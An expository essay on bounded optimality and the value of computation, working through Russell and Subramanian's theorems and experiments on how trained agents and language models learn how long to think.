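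In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) rejects the common view that an act is rational if it results from rational deliberation. He gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Relying on quick answers may be a sensible habit for someone with limited time, but this answer is still a mistake. He concludes that acts, methods of deliberation and ways of choosing a method should each be judged separately. He also thinks the regress of deciding how to decide is harmless, because people face only the first few levels, and the best thing to do at a very high level may be nothing.

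Bounded optimality is compatible with this position because it ranks programs, not individual acts. If a bounded-optimal chess program blunders under time pressure, the move is still a mistake. Similarly, a language model can be bounded-optimal even if one of its chains of thought is wasteful, because a program that avoided this waste might lose more elsewhere than it saved.

### When every second costs the same

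Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a simple machine. Its task consists of separate episodes that each end with an action. A program is a list of decision procedures that the machine runs in order. Each procedure has a run time t and a quality q, the expected reward of the action it recommends. After running the whole list, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure.

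Suppose that every second of delay costs c. A program's value is then the highest quality on its list minus c times the total run time. Theorem 2 states that the best program consists of a single procedure, the one with the highest value of

q − c·t

The proof is that if we delete everything from any list except its highest-quality procedure, the machine takes the same action as before, and no later.

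The following table applies the theorem to three invented procedures. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so quality is the chance of being right.

| Procedure | Quality | Run time | Value at c = 0.002 | Value at c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.60 | 1 second | 0.598 | 0.59 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 5 seconds | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Slow | 0.90 | 20 seconds | 0.86 | 0.70 |

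At the lower value of c, the slow procedure is the bounded-optimal program, and at the higher value, the medium one is. The two tie at about c = 0.0067, where the slow procedure's extra 0.10 in quality equals the penalty for its extra 15 seconds. Above c = 0.05, the quick procedure is best. Combining procedures doesn't help. At c = 0.01, running the quick procedure and then the medium one gives 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74, slightly less than the medium one alone.

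The expression q − c·t has the same form as the net reward of a metalevel policy, so the theorem also covers a procedure that decides case by case when to stop. Here t is the procedure's average run time, which must include the time it spends deciding whether to stop.

Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that no real task has a fixed cost of time forever, because the loss of utility cannot grow without limit. They consider a fixed cost a useful approximation for short delays, such as keeping a taxi waiting.

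### Unpredictable deadlines and the mail sorter

A deadline changes which program is best. If the agent knows the deadline, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If the deadline is unpredictable, a sequence of procedures can do better, because the machine has a rough answer ready if the deadline comes early.

Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 40 seconds, and that the machine receives a signal when it arrives and can act at once on the best answer it has. The medium procedure alone finishes in time with probability 35/40 and is worth 0.70, more than either of the others alone. Now let the machine run all three in order of speed. It has the quick answer from second 1, the medium one from second 6 and the slow one from second 26, so the program's value is

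5/40 × 0.60 + 20/40 × 0.80 + 14/40 × 0.90 = 0.79

Trying every sequence is impractical because the number of sequences grows very fast with the number of procedures. Russell and Subramanian show that there is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, and they give an algorithm that builds it step by step. The algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of procedures multiplied by their total run time.

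Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and if the machine hasn't finished with the current letter by then, it must send that letter to a reject bin. A real sorter of the time used a single neural network on a chip. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), and gave the program a choice of 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds.

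The best sequence and the best single network both peaked when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more utility per second than the single network on the same hardware. Two simpler designs, which picked the network with a 50% or 90% chance of finishing before the next letter arrived, did no better than the best single network. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them, because a fast network had usually produced an address before time ran out. In another test, the sequence's advantage grew as the intervals between letters became more variable, with the average held at 20 seconds.

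The sequence could not have done worse than the single network, because the algorithm's search includes sequences of one network. So the simulation measures only the size of the gain, which depends on the assumed accuracy curve and arrival times.

### Learning a program that is nearly optimal

The calculations so far require the designer to know every procedure's quality. Russell and Subramanian also considered a system that has to learn the procedures and their qualities from experience. Their Theorem 7 addresses this case and is the original result connecting learning with bounded optimality.

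The method has two stages. For each possible run time, a learning algorithm studies training episodes and returns one procedure, together with an estimate of its quality. An assembly algorithm then builds the program that would be best if the estimates were correct. The learning can go wrong in two ways. A learned procedure may be worse than the best procedure with the same run time, by at most ε except with probability δ. An estimate may also be wrong, by at most ε_q except with probability δ_q. Theorem 7 states that the assembled program l then satisfies

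V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in the optimal program.

The proof compares three programs: the optimal program, a version of it with each procedure replaced by the learned procedure of the same run time, and the program that the assembly algorithm chooses. Replacing the procedures loses at most ε. The assembly algorithm may reject the resulting program, but only in favour of one whose estimated value is at least as high. Estimation errors could understate the rejected program's value by up to ε_q and overstate the chosen program's value by up to ε_q, so the total loss is at most ε + 2ε_q.

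For example, suppose ε is 0.02, ε_q is 0.01, and both failure probabilities are 0.01. If the optimal program has three procedures, the learned program falls short of it by at most 0.04 with at least 94% probability. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 26,500 episodes are enough to estimate one procedure's quality this accurately, by a standard statistical bound.

The stated probability may be slightly too high. The assembly algorithm compares estimates for all the learned procedures, so overestimating a procedure outside the optimal program could cause it to choose wrongly. A more cautious calculation would therefore count every estimate, not just m of them. This correction requires few extra episodes, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ_q.

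The theorem's assumptions limit it more:

- For every run time, the learning algorithm must find a procedure close to the best one possible. Learning theorists have proved this for some restricted kinds of procedure.
- The designer knows how long each procedure takes, and knows the price of time or the probabilities of the deadlines.
- The assembly step is exact, so it always finds the program with the highest estimated value.
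- Training episodes come from the same fixed distribution as the episodes on which the program will later run.

In any environment, the theorem guarantees a program close to the best one that can be made from such procedures. Neural network training may not meet the theorem's conditions, because it adjusts all of the network's behaviour together, with no separate procedure for each run time and no exact assembly at the end.

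Theorem 7 also places the learning algorithm outside the agent, so the time spent on learning doesn't count against the program. Oesterheld and colleagues show why it can be hard to include learning in the agent. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and predicts its reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of the prediction. They prove that an agent can meet this standard for all hypotheses computable within a given time limit, but that the agent generally needs slightly more time than the limit.

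If the agent did stay within the limit, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never test the hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option. A learning agent therefore cannot fairly test every program that runs as fast as it does. Oesterheld and colleagues present their standard as an alternative to bounded optimality. Bounded-optimal programs are hard to design, whereas there are general methods for building agents that meet the new standard. However, these agents are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the long run.

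### Optimal up to a faster machine

A small change in the machine can change which program is strictly bounded optimal, so Russell and Subramanian define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. In the main version of the definition, this must hold in the worst case for all sufficiently complex environments. The idea comes from the theory of algorithms, where two methods count as equally efficient even if one takes twice as long as the other on every input.

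Under this looser standard, one program can serve for many different time pressures. Russell and Subramanian's program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on time units, one after another. Suppose some other program acts at time t. One program in the sequence was built for a deadline between t and 2t, so its answer is at least as good. Running the sequence through the end of that program takes less than 4t, so a machine four times faster finishes it by time t.

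The combined program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can stop then. If each second carries a penalty c, the best time to stop depends on c, so Russell and Subramanian have to calculate a target quality from c and supply it to the program, which stops when it reaches that quality.

The looser standard does little to show whether a system thinks the right amount. A program that performs four times as many computations as necessary can meet it with k = 4, because a machine four times faster completes them all in the same time. A language model that wrote 1,000 tokens where 250 would do could pass in the same way, although its owner would be paying for four times as many tokens as needed.

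### Lookup tables and the choice of problems

One odd consequence of Definition 6 is that a bounded-optimal program need not think at all. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, so a table with the best reply to each fits easily into 8 megabytes. If the machine can look up a reply in one time step, the table plays perfectly and without delay, and no other program can score higher. Russell and Subramanian accept such results because they are concerned first with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". A table for chess would need far more entries than any computer could store, so a chess program has to compute.

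A table can also store decisions about thinking. In the example with two options, the best policy is to take another sample at a lead of −1, 0 or 1 and stop at −2 or 2, so the table needs only five entries. A program using this table follows the VOC exactly without calculating it. So if a program doesn't visibly deliberate, or has nothing inside it that looks like a VOC, that is no evidence against bounded optimality.

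Every program is also optimal for some task. If the utility is 1 when the history of the world is exactly what a given program would produce, and 0 otherwise, that program is bounded-optimal, however foolish it is. A less contrived case is the "heaven" environment described in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where the reward is 1 forever whatever the agent does, so all programs tie for best. Calling a system bounded-optimal is therefore meaningful only if one specifies the machine, the environments and the utility function, and doesn't choose them afterwards to fit the system.

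Even an honest designer has to decide which problems to include and how likely each one is. Das observes that bounded optimality leaves this open, and that the designer's beliefs about the problems may be completely wrong. These decisions can change which program is optimal. Suppose a machine can run two programs and cannot tell easy problems from hard ones before it starts. A correct answer scores 1, and each second of thinking loses 0.02. One program answers at once and is right on every easy problem and half of the hard ones. The other thinks for 10 seconds and is right on every easy problem and 90% of the hard ones. If 30% of problems are hard, the fast program is optimal, averaging 0.85 against 0.77 for the slow one. If 70% are hard, the slow program is optimal, averaging 0.73 against 0.65.

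Das proposes using the problems the agent would meet in real-world deployment, and testing it on problems as realistic as possible. Since it is usually impossible to prove a program optimal for such a set, he would settle for the best known program. He adds that an agent with many tasks may have to be worse at each one than a specialist with the same resources, because time spent on one task is unavailable for the others. Real problems also change over time. Russell and Subramanian's learning result assumes a fixed distribution of episodes, which they concede is too restrictive because what an agent learns may change the problems it meets next.

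## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that reward training produces the right amount of thinking uses both standards. The value of computation describes what the training reward measures, and bounded optimality describes the best result training could reach. The argument has five premises:

1. The reward for the final decision, minus the price of the computations that led to it, is the net value of a metalevel policy.
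2. The possible settings of a network's weights are the programs of a fixed machine, so the setting with the highest expected net reward is bounded-optimal by definition.
3. The cost of deciding whether to think is already part of the cost of the network's own steps.
4. Training gets close to the best setting.
5. The price of computation and the problems in training match those in use.

If all five premises hold, the trained system is close to the best program its network can run on the problems it will meet. Premises 1 and 2 are true by construction once the designer has chosen a suitable reward and a network. Premise 3 is true by construction for some designs, including ordinary reasoning models. Premises 4 and 5 are empirical.

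### What holds by construction

Premise 1 restates Hay and colleagues' formula for the value of a policy, which is the quantity that training on net reward maximises.

The premise fails if the designer penalizes computation in some other way. Suppose a model can write 100 tokens and be right 50% of the time, or write 1,000 tokens and be right 58% of the time, with a penalty of 0.0001 per token. The short attempt has the higher net reward, 0.49 against 0.48. If the designer applies the penalty only when the answer is correct, the short attempt scores 0.495 and the long one 0.522, because tokens in wrong answers no longer lower the score. Training could then maximize this score and still produce a model that thinks too long.

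In robotics, a version of premise 1 doesn't require anyone to set a price on computation. In *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides how long a robot's planner may compute. While the planner works on the next plan, the robot carries out a fixed sequence of actions without correcting it. More planning time gives a better plan, but the robot drifts further from its predicted path and reacts later to obstacles. They call this trade-off the "physical" value of computation, in contrast to the "economic" value, which depends on a price that the designer chooses. They show that the rewards from each planning period add up to exactly the robot's total reward for the task, so a policy that learns how long to plan is maximising the original objective. They define the value of one planning time relative to another as the difference between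 their Q-values. This has the same form as the value of continuing minus the value of stopping, with the shortest planning time in place of stopping.

Premise 2 depends on what counts as the machine. A network's layers and the code that samples its tokens together fit Russell and Subramanian's definition of a machine, and the weights are then the program. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 2^(128 billion) possible programs, which is a finite number, so at least one of them is best. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, and a single network architecture is a restricted machine.

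The processor that runs the network could also run many programs that no setting of the network can implement, and some of them may be much better. If "the machine" means the processor, premise 2 is false, and the best setting is only the best of a small subset of the programs the processor could run.

Even when premise 2 holds, the best setting may not follow the VOC. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between two options with a penalty of 0.005 per sample. Its network might receive the number of samples taken so far but get their results only after it stops. The best setting of this network always takes three samples and earns 0.525, compared with 0.532 for the best rule. This setting is bounded-optimal for its machine, but it takes a third sample when the first two agree, where the VOC is slightly negative, and it often stops at a lead of one, where the VOC is +0.009.

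Training can produce decisions that match the VOC only if the policy class contains the best metalevel policy or something close to it. Hay built a policy class for the board game Hex that included the search rules of UCT and of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as special cases, so the best policy in the class could not be worse than either. Hay started training from UCT and found policies that beat it when the number of computations was small.

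Premise 3 is easiest to see in a language model. At each step the network calculates a probability for every possible next token, including the marker that ends its reasoning. The same calculation therefore determines both whether the reasoning stops and how it continues, and the penalty per token covers both. If the model writes a sentence about whether to check its work, the penalty applies to those tokens too.

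The premise fails if a separate controller decides when to stop and nobody counts its time. In the two-option example, suppose each consultation of the controller reduces net reward by 0.002. An agent that consults it before every sample and again before stopping does so 4.6 times on average, which lowers its net reward from 0.532 to 0.523. Always taking three samples requires no controller and earns more. A program that consults the controller only after every second sample makes the same decisions as the first agent and earns 0.528, but a designer who ignores the controller's time has no reason to look for it. Adding another controller to decide when to consult the first would bring back the regress that Thorstad discusses.

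Magnino and colleagues assume in their equations that choosing the planning time is instantaneous, which is reasonable if the policy runs much faster than the planner. None of these cases includes the computation used in training.

### Neural training and the 1995 theorem

Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 7 is the closest thing to a proof of premise 4, although they intended it mainly to illustrate how learning can converge on a bounded-optimal program. Neural training easily meets some of the theorem's assumptions. Run times are known because a training system can count the tokens in each attempt, and the penalty for time is known because the designer sets it. A fixed set of training problems gives a fixed distribution of episodes, although users' problems may differ.

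The theorem also assumes that the procedures come from a finite language. A network's weight settings are finite in number too, but there are so many that, by the standard bound for finite classes, choosing one whose expected reward is within 0.02 of the best would take about 440 trillion episodes for the 8-billion-weight model. Networks learn useful behaviour from far fewer episodes, so something other than the theorem must explain their success.

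No one has proved that policy-gradient training of large networks finds a procedure close to the best one available, which is the theorem's main requirement. Such training changes the weights in small steps, so it can end at a setting that no small step improves even though a much better one exists.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm learns a separate procedure for each run time, so evidence about a 20-second procedure doesn't depend on how the 5-second one behaves. But a network uses the same weights for attempts of every length, and training provides evidence only about the lengths it tries. If a model has learned to stop after about 200 tokens, training will rarely show what 2,000 would achieve.

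Finally, neural training lacks the exact assembly step that limits the loss from inaccurate quality estimates to 2ε_q, so it has no corresponding limit.

The theorem also concerns a weaker optimum than premise 4 does. Its programs run the same procedures in the same order in every episode, unless a deadline interrupts them. When each second of computation subtracts the same amount from the reward, the best such program spends the same time on easy and hard problems. A network can stop early on some problems and late on others, so its best setting may be better than the theorem's optimum, but Theorem 7 does not guarantee that training will find that setting.

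Without premise 4, only the weak claim remains.

Without premise 5, training can succeed completely and still produce a bad policy. Suppose the agent in the two-option example learns the best rule for a computation cost of 0.005 per sample and is then used where the true cost is 0.02. The total cost of its 3.6 samples is now 0.072, and its net reward is 0.478, less than the 0.5 it would get by guessing. Taking one sample would earn 0.508. No computation cost has to be set for Magnino and colleagues' robot, but delay must be as harmful in its training environment as in the real world.

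### Three meanings of "converges"

Premise 4 is that training gets close to the best setting. This could mean that the trained system earns nearly the same net reward as the best policy, that it makes the same decisions about when to stop, or that it contains an estimate of the VOC and acts on it. Reward training directly optimizes only net reward.

Two stopping rules can earn nearly the same net reward while making different decisions about when to stop. In the two-option example, waiting for a difference of three earns only 0.002 less than waiting for a difference of two, but takes about twice as many samples. If each attempt is scored only as a success or a failure, it would take roughly 400,000 attempts with each rule to distinguish them reliably. When the penalty per sample is about 0.0044, the two rules earn exactly the same net reward, and both are optimal.

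A wrong stopping decision lowers expected net reward by the absolute value of the VOC in that state. At a lead of two, the VOC is −0.0013. An agent that waits for a lead of three reaches a lead of two, in either direction, about 1.7 times per problem, so its unnecessary samples there lose 0.0022 in net reward per problem. A policy's shortfall in net reward is the sum of such losses, each weighted by how often it occurs. A small shortfall therefore rules out stopping mistakes that are both frequent and large. The policy may still make rare mistakes, or frequent ones that each lose very little, and these frequent small mistakes can double the amount of computation.

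An agent can make the same stopping decisions without an internal estimate of the VOC. For example, two agents might both sample until the lead reaches two. One stores the leads at which to stop. The other stores, for each lead, the expected improvement in its choice from further sampling and the expected number of samples this would take. At a lead of one, the expected improvement is 0.022 and the expected number of samples is 2.6. If each sample reduces the reward by 0.005, the total reduction is 0.013, which is less than the improvement, so the agent continues.

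The two agents behave identically until the cost per sample changes. If it rises to 0.01, the second agent can calculate that 2.6 samples would cost 0.026, more than the expected improvement, and stop. The first keeps sampling until the difference is two and earns 0.514, whereas stopping after one sample would earn 0.518. Training on reward at a single cost per sample gives no reason to prefer the second agent.

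A designer can build an explicit estimate of the VOC into the agent. Callaway and colleagues based their learning method on the observation that the VOC lies between the myopic value of computation and the value of perfect information. Their agent therefore has an estimate of the VOC from the start, and the open question is how accurate that estimate becomes. An inaccurate estimate can produce worse decisions than a stored rule, as the myopic estimate does at a lead of one.

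### When a bounded agent has converged

Researchers also say that an agent has converged when it has stopped changing, whether or not it has become good. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines convergence for agents with a finite number of internal states, where a state includes the agent's weights, its memory and its rules for updating them. This limits memory but not computing time, so it is narrower than Russell and Subramanian's idea of a machine.

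Abel and colleagues give two definitions:

- An agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states that could reproduce all its future behaviour can fall no further. They call this final number the limiting size.
- An agent's performance has converged when its distortion can fall no further. Distortion is the largest difference in expected future performance between two occasions on which the agent is in the same internal state. Its final value is the limiting distortion.

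An agent that has finished learning and always waits for a difference of two has a limiting size of five, with three states in which it takes another sample and two in which it chooses an option. During training it may need many more states, because its response to the same difference changes as its weights change.

An agent that always guesses immediately needs only one state and has zero distortion, so it has converged by both definitions. But it earns 0.5 when 0.532 is available. Every bounded agent's behaviour eventually converges by the first definition, because the number of states needed never rises and cannot fall below one. Premise 4 therefore requires the agent to converge, in Abel and colleagues' sense, on behaviour that is close to the best available.

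The definitions also help in interpreting a learning curve that has levelled off. Abel and colleagues prove that behaviour can converge before or after performance, although the two tend to coincide in standard reinforcement learning problems. Steady performance is therefore weak evidence of a settled stopping rule. In the two-option example, an agent could drift between waiting for a difference of two and a difference of three with hardly any change in its average net reward, even though waiting for three takes twice as much computation. Plotting the number of computations alongside the reward would reveal the drift.

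### Thrift without restraint

If all five premises hold, the system avoids computations whose cost exceeds their benefit, at least where such waste is frequent or large. It doesn't necessarily keep its total computation below a fixed level, because the amount worth doing depends on what is at stake.

Hay and colleagues' limit says that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. If every utility in a problem becomes ten times larger, the value of perfect information does too, so the limit rises tenfold. Dividing c by ten has the same effect. The best policy also changes in the same way in both cases, because the ranking of policies depends only on the ratio of the utilities to c.

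For the two-option example, the results are:

| Stakes relative to price | Difference at which to stop | Average samples | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before (price 0.005) | 2 | 3.6 | 16.7 |
| 10 times higher | 6 | 17.4 | 167 |
| 100 times higher | 10 | 29.9 | 1,667 |

The number of samples the agent takes grows much more slowly than the limit here, because each additional step in the lead makes the agent much more certain. If the cost per sample falls by a factor of 100, the agent takes about eight times as many samples, so its total computation cost falls. Other problems don't show this slow growth. When the second option's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, Hay and colleagues' maximum number of samples is close to 1/(4c), where c is the cost per sample, so a tenfold fall in c raises the maximum from 47 to 497.

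A designer who wants restraint has to add it separately, for example by setting a budget that ends computation when it runs out. A well-trained agent would then save computation for the decisions where it is worth most, but would still use the whole budget whenever the stakes were high enough. Current models may not adjust to the stakes this closely. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites work by Fan and colleagues in which reasoning models dividing a shared token budget among problems responded only weakly to how many points each problem was worth.

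## Small systems where the learned policy can be checked

Premise 4, that training gets close to the best setting, is easiest to test on problems small enough to solve exactly. Researchers can then compare the trained policy's net reward with the highest net reward any policy could achieve. Few experiments allow this comparison. Most show only that a trained policy beats a fixed amount of thinking or some other simple rule, which supports the weak claim but does not settle the strong one.

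### Three tasks with a known optimum

The method that Callaway and colleagues developed, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the VOC of each computation from quantities that are easier to calculate:

estimated VOC = w₁ × myopic gain + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of partial information − w₄ × price

The myopic gain is the myopic value of computation before subtracting the computation cost. The value of partial information is the expected gain from learning the full truth about only the facts the computation concerns, such as the risk to one city in the tornado example. The first three weights add up to 1, which keeps the estimated benefit between the myopic gain and the value of perfect information. The fourth is at least 1 and can be higher because one computation may lead to others, which have their own costs. The agent performs the computation with the highest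 estimate and stops when no estimate is positive.

Training only has to find good weights. Each step tests one set, measures its average net reward over a batch of problems, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next set. This maximises the same quantity as policy-gradient training, but by a different method.

The first task is the stock prediction described earlier, with a limit of 29 thoughts. Callaway and colleagues calculated the exact VOC in every state by working backwards from the limit. The quantities in their formula explained 90.8% of the variation in the VOC when each thought subtracted 0.001 from the reward, and 100% when each subtracted 0.1. The second case was easy because the VOC was practically equal to the myopic value, which the formula already contains.

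The learned policy's net reward was at most 5.19% below the optimum at any computation cost. The gap was widest at a cost of 0.001, and above 0.0025 it was too small to distinguish from chance in 3,000 test problems. The policy's net reward was also 20.3% higher than the myopic rule's on average, but this is a less demanding test than the comparison with the optimum, because the myopic rule always stops after one thought in this task. At a cost of 0.001, the myopic rule's net reward is 0.332, while an agent that always thinks 21 times gets 0.457.

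In the second task, the agent chooses one of two to five options with unknown success rates, after simulating them up to 24 times in total. For this task, Callaway and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network, a general-purpose neural network that learns the Q-value of each choice from experience. An agent that guesses without simulating earns 0.5, so the last column of the table shows what share of the possible improvement over 0.5 each policy achieved.

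| Policy | Average net reward | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | 100% |
| Blinkered rule | 0.656 | 98% |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 96% |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 63% |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | 50% |
| Always think as long as possible | 0.20 | worse than guessing |

The learned policy reached 99.1% of the optimal net reward. The deep Q-network did worse than the myopic rule, although it trained on more than 200,000 problems, over five times as many as the learned policy needed. The network was off-the-shelf, and better tuning might have helped. Still, the near-optimal result came from a policy class that the researchers had built around the VOC, while the network guided only by net reward obtained half of the possible improvement.

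The third task is to plan a route through a branching tree in which every state gives a reward of +1 or −1. The agent knows the layout and can reveal individual rewards before it sets off, with a deduction from its score for each one. A tree with three levels of choices has 15 states. Each reward may be unknown, +1 or −1, so there are about 14 million possible states of knowledge. A fourth level raises this to about 600 trillion. Callaway and colleagues therefore calculated the optimum only for trees with two or three levels, where the learned policy achieved 98.4% of the optimal score. Over all trees of up to six levels, the policy earned 0.392 per action and the myopic rule 0.307.

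The tornado problem has no known optimum either. Callaway and colleagues compared their learned policy with one that spreads its simulations evenly over the cities. The learned policy made better evacuation decisions, even after they accounted for the time it spent choosing simulations, which was equivalent to at most one simulation.

### Agents that pay for thinking with time

Some designers set no penalty for each computation, because thinking already uses up time in which the agent could act. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a small recurrent network to navigate mazes in episodes of 20 seconds. The agent has to find a hidden reward and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. A move takes 400 milliseconds. Instead of moving, the agent can spend 120 milliseconds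 imagining a route of up to eight moves, using a model of the maze that it learned in training. Imagining a route changes what the network does next, though it provides no new information about the maze. It is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 of a move on average.

After eight million episodes of policy-gradient training, the agents chose to imagine a route rather than move in about 30% of their decisions. They imagined roughly 19 routes and made 44 moves per episode, while an agent that never stopped to think could make 50 moves. The trained agents imagined routes more often when the goal was far away and at the start of each new trip. The 94 people who attempted the same task also thought longest in those situations.

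Jensen and colleagues found that their agents took close to the fewest possible moves, but compared the agents' amount of thinking only with human thinking times. An agent could take nearly the shortest route and still think too much, because imagining a route takes time without adding moves. The match with people doesn't rule this out, since people may also misjudge how long to think. The training objective also included a bonus for varied choices, to encourage exploration, so the agents were not trained purely to collect rewards.

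A network can also learn to gain thinking time that its designers did not provide. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that plays a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, each box on a target adds 1, and finishing adds 10. The network performs a fixed amount of computation per step, so it can think longer only by taking more steps. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which leaves the puzzle unchanged and loses 0.1 per step.

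Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that most of this circling serves to give the network more time to compute. They trained simple classifiers to read the planned box movements from the network's internal activity. The plans were less accurate when circling began than at comparable moments (51% against 68%), and they then improved 60% faster per step. They also replaced circles with the same number of steps in which the network computed without moving. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.

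The plans do affect behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) steered a similar network's moves by altering its plans. They also found that the plans emerged in training together with the ability to benefit from extra computation. Taufeeque and colleagues found no internal estimate of how good each plan was, though they have low confidence that none exists. The network may have learned when to circle without containing anything like an estimate of the VOC.

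Nobody has calculated how much circling would be best. Giving the network six free thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. Under the training penalty, those steps would cut reward by 0.6. If the improvement means 4.7 more solved levels per hundred, the bonus for finishing would add 0.47 on average. Solving a level also ends the step penalty early, and if that saved 80 steps per additional solved level, the total gain would be about 0.85. The free steps also eliminated about 75% of the early circling, so their net penalty would be below 0.6. The network probably thinks slightly too little, but these figures are too rough to be sure.

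Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new networks that could stand still, at a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 per step. The lower the penalty, the more the networks stood still instead of circling. But the total number of steps they spent circling or standing still stayed about the same or fell slightly. If the penalty were halved, the best policy would think at least as much, and usually more. The networks had learned to gain time in the way that was penalized less, but there was little sign that they adjusted how much time they gained.

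### Planning or reacting

In real-time games, the game continues while the agent plans. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, took planners that simulate many possible continuations before choosing a move and trained a small network, the gate, to decide how long the planner should run. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate chooses between one and four frames. Until the plan is ready, the agent plays the moves its network suggests without search. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate chooses, so every policy uses the same total amount of search, and differences between policies come from how they divide it among decisions.

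The gate outscored the best fixed budget in Pac-Man (2,370 to 2,149), Snake (16.5 to 14.9) and Tetris (45.6 to 27.6). The best fixed budget in Tetris was three frames, which the gate never used. The gate reacted within one frame when the board was nearly empty and mostly planned for two or four frames when it was crowded. In Pac-Man, it planned longest when the nearest ghost was far away. A nearby ghost makes a good move more important but also makes delay more dangerous.

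Muppidi and colleagues also tested versions of the board games Hex and Go in which thinking runs down a clock. The gate's average score was 0.58 in Hex and 0.59 in Go, where 0.5 means an even match. The best fixed budgets scored 0.43 and 0.51, and the best hand-designed rules scored 0.46 and 0.50. Running the gate takes negligible time compared with a search, so premise 3 holds to a good approximation. These results strongly support the weak claim, but they don't show how close the gate came to the best possible policy, because every comparison was with a fixed budget or a simple rule.

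In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a policy to choose between reacting at once and making a short, medium or long plan. The reactive network performs well only on the half of the tasks it trained on. The planner performs well on all of them, but each step of planning depth subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Each action also subtracts 1, so all scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The table's third column gives the best strategy that always reacts or always plans to the same depth. The last column gives the best result from retraining the policy with one of its inputs removed.

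| Task | Learned policy | Best fixed strategy | Best with one input removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | −24.3 | −44.7 | −20.9 |
| Key and door | −25.1 | −27.2 | −26.1 |
| Robot arm | −12.2 | −30.0 | −12.1 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −24.5 | −19.1 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −41.2 | −37.9 |

The learned policy beat every fixed strategy on all five tasks. Labiosa and Hanna did not calculate the optimal score, but their last set of results shows that the learned policy fell short of it. A policy can always ignore an input, so the best policy with all the inputs must do at least as well as any policy with fewer. In the box-pushing task, a policy trained without the distance to the goal scored −20.9 over 30 training runs, while the full policy scored −24.3, which is at least 3.4 below the optimum. The same reasoning gives a shortfall of at least 1.7 in the navigation task.

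When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the policy planned less often, as it should. But the proportions of short, medium and long plans hardly changed. They infer that the policy had learned when to plan but not how long to plan.

In a third experiment, described in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the deep Q-network on 46 Atari games and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every decision. A standard agent looks at the screen and chooses an action 12 times a second. Their agent also chooses how long to repeat the action, so it can decide as rarely as 1.5 times a second. For each game, they set the penalty to the average reward per decision of a fully trained standard agent. The standard agent's penalties therefore cancel out its reward, while an agent that matched its score with half as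 many decisions would keep half of its reward.

The trained agents made 3.6 decisions a second on average, 3.4 times fewer than the standard agent, and scored higher in 75% of the games. In Pong they decided more often as the ball approached their paddle and less often after hitting it. The comparison of scores is not entirely even, because both kinds of agent made 40 million decisions in training, and agents that repeat actions for longer see more of the game per decision. The result supports only the weak claim anyway, because the baseline agent makes decisions at a fixed rate.

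Orenstein and colleagues also trained agents with penalties per decision from a tenth of the original to ten times as much, for 10 million decisions each. A higher penalty consistently produced fewer decisions. But in Pong, agents trained with high penalties scored about as well as the others with far fewer decisions. Their policies would have earned more net reward at the lower penalties than the agents trained at those penalties did. Orenstein and colleagues suspect that a low penalty only weakly pushes training towards fewer decisions, and that longer training would reduce the excess decisions. In their main experiment, the Pong agents did cut their decision rate late in training, after they were already playing well.

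### Language models and world models

For language models, the closest experiment to the argument is the one by De Sabbata and colleagues, who call their method RaM, short for rational metareasoning. Their score for a chain of reasoning z is

log π(correct answer | question, z) − log π(correct answer | question) − 0.1 × number of tokens in z

where π is the model's own probability. At this price, each token has to multiply the chance of a correct answer by about 1.1 to pay for itself.

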